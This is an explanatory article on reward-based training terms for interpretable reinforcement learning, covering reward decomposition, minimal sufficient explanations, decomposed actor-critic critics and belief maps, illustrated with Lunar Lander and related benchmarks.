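# Reward-based losses for interpretable reinforcement learning

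## What is a reward-based loss for interpretability?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Most agents today run on neural networks, so an engineer can see which action the agent takes and how much reward it collects, but has to guess why it chose that action over the others. Researchers can examine the agent after training, or they can change the training to make it easier to understand. Changing the training usually means adding a term to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Here, *reward-based loss* means a training term that consists of rewards, or changes the reward, and is meant to make the agent easier to understand.

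### A lander and its score

Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, an open-source practice environment, is small enough to describe in full. A simulated spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and must land on a pad. At every step the agent receives a *state* of eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for the angle, one for the rate of turn, and two that show whether each leg is touching the ground. It then picks one of four *actions*: do nothing, fire the main engine, fire the left engine, or fire the right engine. The environment gives a *reward* that rises as the lander nears the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, while each frame of thrust subtracts 0.3 points for the main engine and 0.03 for a side engine. A crash subtracts 100 points and a safe landing adds 100. An episode, or attempt, ends when the craft crashes,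 leaves the screen or comes to rest, and a total of 200 points counts as a solution.

The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A good policy is one with a high *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ at 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 now if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away. This gives the agent a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner.

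The *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The lander has four Q-values in every state, one per action. In Q-learning, a neural network with weights θ estimates them, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random moves for exploration. Training minimises the squared gap between the estimate and a slightly better-informed one:

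$$\mathcal{L}_Q(\theta) = \big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-) - Q(s, a; \theta)\big)^2$$

Here s′ is the next state, and θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights, which keeps the target fixed for a while. Suppose the network estimates the value of firing the main engine at 95. The lander fires it, earns 2 points, and reaches a state where the network estimates the value of the best action at 100. The target is 2 + 0.99 × 100 = 101, so the estimate was 6 too low and the loss is 6² = 36. Training then raises the estimate slightly.

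Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. They raise the probability of actions that led to a high return and lower the probability of the others. An actor-critic method trains an actor, which chooses the actions, together with a critic, which estimates the expected return. The actor learns from whether an action did better or worse than the critic's estimate. Policy gradient methods also handle continuous controls, such as a throttle, where Q-learning would have to search infinitely many actions for the best one.

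### What the Q-value leaves out

Suppose the trained lander values firing the main engine at 142 and doing nothing at 139, so it fires. The 3-point gap might come from 9 points for reduced crash risk minus 6 points for fuel, or from 4 points for drifting closer to the pad minus 1 point for fuel. An engineer would want to know whether the lander fired to avoid a crash or to improve its approach, but can't tell from the Q-values because many different sets of components add up to the same total. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes the problem as one of reward components being combined into a single number before the agent learns from them.

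That loss of information is avoidable, because the designer wrote the reward as a sum. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander* is the same environment with the reward left as four numbers: crash or landing, a shaping term that guides the descent, main-engine fuel and side-engine fuel. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) splits the reward of a continuous-throttle version into nine parts, with separate entries for angle, position, velocity and each leg. Reward decomposition learns one Q-value per part. The agent can still maximise the total, as it does in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), while a person reads the Q-value for each part.

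### The general form

Reward decomposition is one way to build understanding into training. A common template covers most of the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{interpretability}}$$

The task loss is whatever the agent would minimise anyway, for instance the Q-learning loss. The interpretability loss is low when the agent has the property that the designer wants, such as an accurate forecast of its own fuel use. The trade-off weight λ sets how much that property counts against the task, and at λ = 0 the ordinary agent comes back. When the term sits in the reward, the same idea appears with the sign turned round, since agents maximise reward:

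$$r'(s, a) = r(s, a) + \lambda\, r_{\text{interpretability}}(s, a)$$

Papers also write λ as k, α or β. A value of 0.1 may be negligible when rewards are in the hundreds and overwhelming when they are in the hundredths, so comparing λ across papers requires checking the reward units. Within one experiment, raising λ can reduce return.

Reinforcement learning researchers added extra loss terms to speed up learning before interpretability researchers adopted the template for a different purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) trained an agent called UNREAL on an actor-critic loss plus several weighted auxiliary losses. One of these rewarded the agent's side-policies for changing the pixels in a patch of the screen, and another trained the network to predict the next reward from three recent frames. On a set of 3D maze tasks,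 UNREAL averaged 87% of expert human performance, compared with 54% for the same agent without the extra losses.

### Three places where the term can act

The template doesn't show how the extra term is used, which matters more than the value of λ. The term can train a head (a separate output that predicts one quantity) that only observes the agent, which leaves the agent unchanged. It can train a head that shares the agent's network, which can change what the agent learns but not what counts as optimal. Or it can be part of the reward, which can change both.

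An observing head is a small network that reads the agent's internal features to predict something, such as how much fuel the lander will burn before touchdown. Training adjusts only the head's own weights and blocks the error signal from flowing back into the agent. λ therefore sets no trade-off and at most alters how fast the head learns. A robotics architecture called Horde is a precedent. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) describes it as many independent learners that make predictions in parallel from a shared set of features, and Jaderberg and colleagues cite it as a system whose predictions had separate weights and did not shape the features. Horde's design does allow predictions to be fed back to the agent as inputs, which would end the isolation.

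If the fuel head shares layers with the agent, its errors also update the weights that the agent uses to choose actions, so those weights have to serve both jobs. UNREAL's gains came from this sharing, since its reward predictor served only to shape the shared features. Sharing can also hurt performance. MacGlashan and colleagues gave an actor-critic agent one output per reward component and found that a naive version did significantly worse than the original over eight benchmark environments. Recovering the lost performance required changing both how the agent combined its paired value estimates and how training handled conflicts between the components' gradients. In Ant, an environment with a four-legged walker, the version without the gradient change did worse than every other method.

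None of this changes the scoring rules. Burning fuel still loses 0.3 points a frame and a landing still earns 100, so policies ranked by return keep their order, and the best policy is still the best. However, a shared head may lead training to a better or worse policy, and a small network may compromise between its tasks.

A term in the reward differs because it can change which policy has the highest total return. Suppose one landing style has a task return of 240 but is jerky and scores 10 on a measure of predictability, while a steadier style has a return of 225 and scores 40. If the predictability score is multiplied by a weight λ and added to the return, the jerky style has the higher total when λ is below 0.5 and the steady style does when λ is above 0.5. In the second case, an agent that learns perfectly will give up 15 points of task return. A bonus that added the same amount to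 every policy would not change their order, but it would also give the agent no reason to become more predictable. Soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues adapted, already adds a bonus to the reward for keeping the agent's choices varied, which prevents the policy from settling too early. Methods that reward predictable behaviour, simple policies or readable reasoning also add a term to the reward, but for a different purpose.

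Reward decomposition fits best with the shared heads, since its heads usually share a network. The fit is imperfect because the agent also uses the sum of these heads' outputs to choose its actions.

### Where surveys put these methods

"Reward-based loss" is not an established category in surveys of the field. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found no consensus on how to classify them. The closest thing to a common scheme, which *TREX* (2026) describes as commonly used, divides methods by when the explanation arises. Intrinsic methods build an agent that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. Post-hoc methods explain a finished agent, for example with a saliency map, which marks the inputs that matter to a choice, or with a simpler, distilled copy of the policy. The scheme also separates global explanations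 of a whole policy from local explanations of one decision.

Reward-based losses do not fit well into the division between intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability. A lander with four reward heads is still an opaque neural network, so it is not intrinsically interpretable in the strict sense. It is not post-hoc either, because the designer has to split the reward before any learning occurs, as Milani, Topin and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022). An observing head is the borderline case, because one could also train it on a frozen agent by letting the agent fly more episodes.

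Other surveys classify methods by what they explain, which puts methods with reward-based losses in different categories. Milani and colleagues distinguish explanations of feature importance, of the learning process and environment, and of long-run policy. Saulières asks whether a method explains a policy, a sequence of events or a single action. Reward decomposition and two other methods illustrate this spread. Yau and colleagues (2020) train a "belief map" of the states that the agent expects to visit. Topin and colleagues (2021) add tree-building moves to the agent's actions, so that its policy takes the form of a decision tree.

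| Method | Milani and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Learning process and environment | Action, by expected reward |
| Belief map | Learning process and environment | Action, by expected sequence |
| Tree-building agent | Feature importance | Policy, readable by its form |

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to having a single category for this family. Its class of reward-explaining methods includes both decomposition and reward shaping, which means rewriting the reward to guide the agent. But it puts the tree-building agent under methods that explain the agent's model. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) draws a similar distinction between splitting the Q-value and modifying the environment's reward. Grouping methods by training objective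 does not follow any of these schemes, but it shows what a method can do to the agent, which grouping by type of explanation does not.

The vocabulary is also unsettled. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) treat interpretability as a property of a model and explainability as an operation performed on it, usually afterwards, but note that many authors use the words as synonyms. Qing and colleagues use "explainability" for both. Here, an agent is "interpretable" if the way it was trained makes it easier for people to understand, even if parts of its network stay opaque. An "explanation" is anything offered to a person as an account of the agent's behaviour, and a "post-hoc explanation" is one produced after training for an agent that was not trained to be explained.

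### Faithfulness and simulatability

An explanation can be clear but wrong, so it must be judged on more than clarity. *Faithfulness*, which surveys often call fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the agent's choice. Qing and colleagues describe two ways to measure it. One compares the readable policy's actions with those of the policy it stands in for. The other alters the agent's actions in the states that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the return changes.

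Checking that an explanation matches an agent's actions is a weaker test than checking that it matches the agent's internal computation. Milani and colleagues discuss methods that convert a network with memory into a small diagram of states and transitions. The agent may act as if it were following the diagram while its network computes something different. They also warn against rationalisations, which are plausible explanations that people trust even though they have no link to the decision.

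How faithful an explanation is depends on where the loss term acts. The observing head is the least likely to harm the agent's performance, but its forecast plays no part in choosing the action. It could predict the lander's fuel use accurately even if fuel had no influence on the decision to fire. Component Q-values have a stronger claim to faithfulness because their sum determines the action, although each can still be a poor estimate of the return it represents.

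*Simulatability* is how well a person can work out the agent's action from the state and what they know of the policy. Glanois and colleagues use the term for a model whose inner workings a human can simulate, which they say depends more on the model's size than its type. For example, a neural network with a handful of nodes may be simulatable, while a very deep decision tree is not. A direct test is to show people a state, ask what the agent will do, and compare their answers with its actual choice. With the lander's four actions, uniform random guessing gets 25% right.

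An agent can do well on one standard and badly on the other. A lander that never fires an engine is perfectly simulatable without any explanation, but it is useless. A lander with nine reward components and four actions produces 36 Q-values in every state. Those values may faithfully record how it chose its action, but nobody can read them all before the next frame.

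## How does splitting the reward explain a choice?

Reward decomposition gives each *reward component*, such as fuel cost or landing bonus, its own Q-value, so a person can compare two actions component by component. Researchers have also found ways to pick out the one or two components that determine a choice.

### Why the parts add up

Suppose the designer wrote the reward as a weighted sum of m components:

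$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

The Q-value of component i under a policy π counts only the rewards of that component:

$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, a_0 = a\Big]$$

Putting the weighted sum into the definition of the ordinary Q-value gives:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_{i} w_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{i} w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{i} w_i Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$$

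The middle step uses the linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the quantities depend on each other. For example, a lander's component Q-values still add up exactly even though burning more fuel may make it crash less often. MacGlashan and colleagues, who give this proof, point out that only the sum has to be linear, so each component can be any function of the state, however complicated.

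The component Q-values do not include the reward weights, so an engineer can halve the weight on fuel and calculate the current policy's score under the new weighting without any training. This score does not predict how an agent trained on the new weights would fly.

During training, each component has its own version of the Q-learning loss, often called a Bellman loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_c(\theta) = \big(r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^{+}; \theta^-) - Q_c(s,a;\theta)\big)^2, \qquad a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

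In the lander example, the lander earned 2 points for firing its main engine and reached a state worth 100. Fuel accounts for −0.3 of those 2 points and everything else for 2.3. If the next state's value of 100 consists of −8 for fuel and 108 for everything else, the fuel target is −0.3 + 0.99 × (−8) = −8.22 and the target for everything else is 2.3 + 0.99 × 108 = 109.22. They sum to 101, the target before the split.

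### From faster learning to explanation

Splitting the reward is older than its use for explanation. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent from subagents, each with its own reward function. Each subagent sends its Q-value for every action to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest summed Q-value. In some problems, a subagent can ignore much of the state, which makes its Q-values simpler to represent.

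Fourteen years later, *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) applied the same reasoning to deep networks. Its architecture, HRA, has one head per reward component. In a test task, an agent collected five fruits placed among ten possible spots on a grid, and HRA had a head for each spot. HRA learned clearly faster than a standard deep Q-network (DQN) with an identical network.

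On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, HRA scored 25,304 points from the usual start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier method. HRA received the positions of the game's objects instead of raw pixels, but a standard actor-critic agent with the same inputs scored only 2,423. HRA also used other domain knowledge and special exploration heads, so splitting the reward does not account for the whole gap.

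In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) used the component Q-values to explain decisions in programs that leave some choices to reinforcement learning. The programmer labels each reward with a type. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) then asked whether the component values from earlier algorithms were accurate enough to serve as explanations, and found that those from HRA were not.

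### Every head must evaluate the same policy

The sum in the derivation holds for one policy π. HRA breaks that condition, because the target for each head uses the next action that is best for that head alone:

$$y_c = r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) presents this loss alongside one with a shared next action, and the two differ only in the choice of that action.

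Summing the heads' Q-values can overestimate the return if each head's value is based on the best actions for its own reward. For example, at a fork in a corridor, turning left earns 1 point for an apple, turning right earns 1 point for a coin, and either turn ends the episode. Without discounting, the apple head values entering the corridor at 1, based on a left turn, and the coin head also values it at 1, based on a right turn. The sum is 2, though no policy can earn more than 1. If a side door before the corridor gave a certain 1.5 points, the agent would walk past it and earn half a point less than it could have. A chart of its Q-values would show the full value of both the apple and the coin, though the agent can get only one of them.

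With a shared next action, all the heads' estimates must be based on the same turn. If the agent breaks the tie by going left, the apple head outputs 1, the coin head outputs 0, and the agent takes the side door.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found HRA making this mistake in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold worth 10 points and a treasure worth 15. Standing directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept moving right, into a wall, until time ran out. Its gold head still predicted reward from a later trip to the gold, which was possible only if the episode continued, and its treasure head predicted reward from the treasure as well. Picking up the treasure would have ended the episode and ruled out the gold reward, so moving into the wall had a higher total predicted value at every step.

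Their own algorithm, drQ, uses the shared action a⁺ from the loss above. They proved that when the Q-values are stored in a table with one entry per state and action, every component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. The proof assumes the usual conditions for Q-learning, which are that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, but in Cliffworld, where the correct values can be computed exactly, the neural-network version ended with almost no error, while HRA's error stayed large.

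Russell and Zimdars had already found that the whole agent reaches a globally optimal policy if each subagent learns with Sarsa, an algorithm whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next. Separate Q-learning leads to worse behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues object that Sarsa's values describe the agent as it was during training, including its random exploratory moves, so a path along a cliff would look more dangerous than it is for the finished agent. The objection is sound in principle, but in Cliffworld the Sarsa version's values were also nearly exact.

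Van Seijen and colleagues knew that their sum was generally not the optimal Q-value, but accepted this because it made the targets easier to learn. They also tried a target in which every head evaluates a uniformly random policy. The values of those heads do sum to the Q-value of that policy, and they gave HRA its best results on the fruit task. The Ms. Pac-Man heads also evaluated a random walk through the maze. However, such a head predicts what a random walker would collect, and the agent does not walk at random. Component Q-values explain a choice only if they all evaluate the policy that the agent follows.

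### Comparing two actions

A *reward difference explanation* (RDX) subtracts the component Q-values of one action from those of another:

$$\Delta_c(s, a_1, a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Each positive difference is a reason to prefer a₁, and each negative one is a reason to prefer a₂. A bar chart can show them all, but with nine components it's hard to see which bars matter. Erwig and colleagues therefore introduced the *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX), the smallest set of positive reasons that together outweigh all the negative ones. Juozapaitis and colleagues named this set MSX⁺ and defined a second set, MSX⁻, to show why every reason in MSX⁺ is needed.

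Suppose the lander scores firing its main engine above doing nothing, with differences of +5 for landing, +1 for staying upright, −2.5 for fuel and −1 for crash risk. The total difference is 5 + 1 − 2.5 − 1 = 2.5 points. The disadvantages add up to 3.5, and landing alone exceeds that, so MSX⁺ contains only landing. An engineer can interpret this as the lander firing because that makes a landing more likely, which outweighs all the disadvantages.

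MSX⁻ contains the fewest disadvantages whose total exceeds the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest reason, with larger disadvantages chosen first. Here landing is the only reason in MSX⁺, so the sum without it is 0, and fuel alone exceeds that. The table adds a second case with the same overall preference.

| | Landing decides | Two reasons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | +5 | +3 |
| Upright | +1 | +3 |
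| Fuel | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Crash | −1 | −1 |
| Total preference | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| MSX⁺ | Landing | Landing, upright |
| MSX⁻ | Fuel | Fuel, crash |

In the right-hand column, fuel and crash risk each give an advantage of 3, so both are needed to exceed 3.5. Together they total 6.

Finding MSX⁺ takes little computation, because it only requires sorting the positive reasons and adding them from the largest down until their sum exceeds the total of the disadvantages. If there are no disadvantages, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty, since the chosen action is better in every respect.

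Erwig and colleagues tested how short these explanations are on a grid with eight fruits and random lightning strikes, which gave nine reward types. In one state, the agent preferred right to left, and the advantage from a single fruit, worth 0.14, outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. Explaining why it preferred right to up took three fruits, worth 0.22 against disadvantages of 0.20. One reward type was enough for the vast majority of action pairs. However, the margins in these two examples are only about 0.02, and an MSX treats the estimated Q-values as exact, so an error of 0.03 in one head could change which reasons suffice.

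### Splitting the critic of an actor-critic agent

These methods assume a short list of actions, while many robots have continuous controls. MacGlashan and colleagues extended decomposition to actor-critic agents with a three-step recipe:

1. Give the critic one output per reward component instead of a single output.
2. Train each output with the algorithm's usual update, using only that component's reward.
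3. Add the outputs back together, with their weights, before improving the actor.

Applying the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC) gives SAC-D, which treats SAC's bonus for varied behaviour as another component with its own output. The plain recipe loses performance, and two corrections make up for the loss.

The first concerns SAC's pair of critics. Critics tend to overestimate, so SAC computes two estimates and uses the lower one. Doing this separately for every component makes the total too low. Say one critic predicts 60 for landing and −10 for fuel, a total of 50, while the other predicts 52 and −4, a total of 48. Taking the lower value of each component gives 52 − 10 = 42, which is below both totals. SAC-D instead uses all the component values from the critic with the lower total, here 52 and −4.

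The other correction deals with conflicting gradients, a common problem when several heads share a network. A weight change that helps one head can hurt another. MacGlashan and colleagues used an existing method, Conflict-Averse Gradient descent (CAGrad), which reweights the heads' gradients at every step so that the head that benefits least improves as much as possible.

They compared the variants on eight simulated control tasks, from the lander to a humanoid walker, with ten training runs per task and settings published for SAC. Across all eight tasks, SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly higher than SAC, but its results varied more. It did significantly better on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, where a two-legged robot crosses obstacles, and the advantage persisted when the team controlled for a timing difference in how the agents trained. They make no strong claim about when such gains will appear.

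Splitting the reward can hurt learning, as it did in Ant, where SAC-D without CAGrad fell far behind SAC. Even an untrained Ant agent rarely fails in a way that ends the episode, so the stored experience held few endings. Because an ending cuts off all future progress, health bonus and control cost at once, each head had a very large error on those rare examples. In SAC, positive and negative components may partly cancel before they reach the critic, which would keep the error smaller. When MacGlashan and colleagues ran a version of Ant that never ends early, both agents improved and the gap between them shrank considerably. CAGrad also helped in the original task because it gives less weight to a head whose error is unusually large.

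That stability comes with slower training. On Bipedal Walker Hardcore, SAC made 174 training steps per second, SAC-D made 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad made 26. The team used a general-purpose solver for CAGrad's extra calculation, so a faster solver might recover some of the lost speed.

### Large components can have little influence

The tallest bar may not be the main reason for an action. Suppose the landing head predicts 90 points at every throttle setting, while the fuel head predicts −5 at half throttle and −8 at full throttle. Landing makes up almost all of the value, but only the fuel prediction differs between the two settings, so fuel explains a choice of half throttle over full. An RDX between the two settings would show this, since the landing bar would be zero, but continuous controls have infinitely many pairs of settings to compare.

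MacGlashan and colleagues' *influence* metric avoids choosing a pair. Ideally, the influence of a component would be the distance between the best policy's action and the action of the best policy trained without that component. Measuring that would require training another agent for every component. They approximate it by asking how far one small step of policy improvement would move if the component disappeared from the critic's total:

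$$I_i(s) = \eta\, \big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \big\rVert$$

Here η is the size of the step and Q₋ᵢ, written with a ¬ in the formula, is the total without component i. It differs from the full total only by wᵢQᵢ, so influence measures how steeply the weighted component rises or falls as the action changes. A component that stays flat over the step has zero influence, however large its value. Dividing a component's influence by the sum of all the components' influences gives its fractional influence.

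At an action exactly at the peak of the total, the components' slopes sum to zero. If there are only two components, their slopes are equal and opposite, so the approximation gives each half the influence regardless of its role. With more components, the shares can differ.

In a recorded run of Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling except at two moments. The penalty had more influence when the robot was about to fall into a pit, until the robot regained its balance. It did again later, when the robot met an obstacle it could not cross and stood still.

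### Faults that the components exposed

Most of the practical evidence for decomposition comes from engineers debugging agents. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained landers with several algorithms and found that the designer's shaping rewards, for low speed and closeness to the pad, drove nearly all decisions, even near the ground, where crash risk should have mattered most. MacGlashan and colleagues used SAC-D and a continuous throttle, and also found that the shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity had a large influence throughout training. Shaping rewards are only meant to guide learning, so a lander that depends on them may be optimizing for something other than a safe landing.

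The lander trained with Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) learned to crash on purpose. Its heads had each minimised a separate penalty, and its reward difference explanation (RDX) showed that doing nothing avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and instability.

The component values also revealed a numerical fault that would have been hard to see in the total. Some heads predicted large positive values for components that could only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the Adam optimiser, whose adaptive steps could push early estimates slightly above zero. Later targets reused those estimates and amplified the error. MacGlashan and colleagues saw crash predictions drift around zero in a similar way and stopped it by capping the target at zero and penalising positive predictions. The cap made the predictions easier to read but did not change how well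 the lander flew.

Another fault was in the lander's inputs. The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the state does not change in between. The landing head therefore predicted a flat value while the true return was rising. Adding a timer for how long the craft had been still cut the typical prediction error from 5.61 to 1.05.

In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the falling penalty had the largest influence early in training, and the robots learned to stand still. Starting that penalty's weight at 0.01 and raising it towards 1 during training got them walking sooner. Both tasks are well-known practice problems, and MacGlashan and colleagues say that SAC-D eventually learns good policies on them without such help. The demonstrations show that the components can point to a fault, but they don't measure how much time an engineer would save on a new problem.

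### What the bars leave out

Someone has to split the reward into components that mean something to people. A reward can be split in infinitely many ways, and van Seijen and colleagues recommend a split in which each component depends on few state variables. Such components are easy to learn but not necessarily easy to understand. A reward that only records success or failure has no obvious split.

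*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to help split the reward. The model reads the code of the reward function, identifies the meaningful parts and rewrites the function to return them separately, while other language-model agents check the code and suggest repairs. The system then simulates the future of an already trained agent, adds up each reward component and shows when each reward should arrive. This requires a simulator and access to the reward code, but no retraining. Kim, Chen and colleagues tested the system on four connected water tanks. They report 96.7% accuracy in matching users' questions to the right explanation tools, which does not establish that the language model splits the reward well.

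Even with sensible components, the bars show what the agent predicts but not how the network computed it. A lander may predict a low crash risk based on its speed or on an accidental pattern in the training data, and the crash bar would be the same. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. To address it, they train masks that pick out the parts of the state relevant to each component. The prediction can also be wrong, as the sign errors showed.

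A single comparison can be ambiguous too. If a robot arm moves left and three objects lie to its left, a favourable bar does not show which object is the target. *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations* (Rietz, Magg and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by showing the agent's current subgoal beside the bars. Saulières lists six works that combine decomposition with another kind of explanation. A related group of methods splits the Q-value over time.

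### Robots, networks and recent work

*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) deals with the ambiguity by changing what counts as an action. A robot arm chooses a point in a camera image and carries out a complete grasp there, so each action has an identifiable object. One network scores every point for shape and another scores it for colour, and the arm grasps where the two scores add up to the most. In a second test, a drone looks for a place to land.

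In one scene, the arm had to pick up cubes in a set order of colours. It chose a blue cube with scores of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape over a red cube with 0.017 and 0.745. The RDX is +0.540 for colour and −0.229 for shape. This means the arm chose the blue cube for its colour, although the red one scored better on shape. Lu and colleagues also passed these numbers to a language model that answers questions in plain English. Their example prompt gets the sign of one difference wrong, which makes the chosen cube look worse than another cube on both colour and shape. Turning the numbers into sentences makes them easier to query, but it adds a step where errors can occur.

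Researchers have also applied reward decomposition to systems with several agents. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024) trained agents to adjust video settings for virtual-reality traffic on a simulated wireless network. The reward combined delay, data rate and the share of packets delivered. Splitting it showed that packet delivery contributed most to good performance, and the team used this to adapt the agents' choices during operation. Their best agents reduced packet loss by up to 67.9% compared with an existing method for adjusting packet size. The agents differ from that method in more than decomposition, so this figure does not show how much the split contributed.

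In robotics, some of the newest work has returned to the original aim of faster learning. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) gives a critic one head per reward component and ranks the components by priority. When two components' gradients conflict, the method removes the part of the lower-priority gradient that opposes the higher-priority one. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) splits a physical robot's critic into a task head and a grasp head so that the robot can learn from fewer and noisier attempts. Both designs produce per-component values that an engineer could inspect, although neither was designed to explain choices.

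## How can an agent record what it expects to happen?

A component Q-value shows how much fuel a lander expects to burn, but not where it expects to fly or when it expects to touch down. Ordinary Q-learning uses that information to compute the values and then discards it. Several methods change training so that the agent, or a network trained alongside it, records the states, features or rewards the agent expects.

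### Two paths with the same value

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that nobody can recover an agent's intended outcome, meaning the future states that made one action look better than another, from its Q-values. They prove this with a small counterexample. An agent starts in state s₀ and moves up to s₁ or down to s₂, with no reward for either move. It then moves up or down once more, and the episode ends. From s₁, moving up earns 2 points and moving down earns 1. From s₂, the rewards are reversed.

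Without discounting, both actions at s₀ have the same Q-value:

$$Q^*(s_0, \text{up}) = 0 + \max(2, 1) = 2, \qquad Q^*(s_0, \text{down}) = 0 + \max(1, 2) = 2$$

An engineer who knows only that the agent values s₀ at 2 can't tell whether it expects to go up twice or down twice. Yau and colleagues conclude that when an environment has several optimal policies, no post-hoc method can guarantee a correct account of what the agent intended. The problem grows with longer chains, where more states can account for the same value. For the same reason, the engineer can't reliably predict an agent's behaviour from that of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

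### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is narrower than its wording suggests because its argument applies only to people who have the Q-values but no model of the environment. Someone who had the full table of Q-values and also knew where each action leads could trace the route. The higher value is for moving up at s₁ and for moving down at s₂, so they would only have to guess how the agent breaks the tie at s₀.

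Forward simulation avoids the theorem by running the finished agent many times from the same state and recording where it goes. This shows what the agent does, which may differ from what it came to expect in training. If a lander trained in still air now flies in wind, simulated flights would show it drifting off the pad, while its Q-values would still reflect landings on it. Yau and colleagues list other sources of mismatch, including chance events, biases in the learning algorithm and the way training reuses stored experience.

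The theorem also doesn't cover what happens inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a trained agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four targets. They used linear probes, very simple classifiers, to read the agent's internal activity at each square of the board. The probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction, far better than probes that saw only the board. When the team altered these internal representations, the agent formed and carried out different plans. An intended outcome can therefore be recovered from a trained network, at least for one agent in one puzzle where researchers guessed the right concepts to look for.

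Researchers can learn more from value estimates by comparing many of them. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) edited single details of game states in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and measured how a trained agent's estimated return changed. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and in 95.6% of the states they tested, the estimate was highest when both were present. For iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7%. These comparisons show which conditions the value estimate depends on, but not which route to the diamond the agent expects to take.

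### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues record the expected route during training in a *belief map*, written H. For each state and action, H(s, a) is itself a table with one entry for every state-action pair. An entry estimates how often the agent will visit that pair later, with later visits discounted. The map learns alongside the Q-values:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

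$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\, H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\big)$$

Here α is the learning rate and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The term 𝟏 is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. It replaces the reward in the Q-value update, so the map counts visits instead of adding up rewards.

In the two-path example, the finished map for moving up has 1s at "s₀, up" and "s₁, up". The map for moving down has 1s at "s₀, down" and "s₂, down". Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives both actions the same Q-value, 0 + 2 = 2, even though their maps are different.

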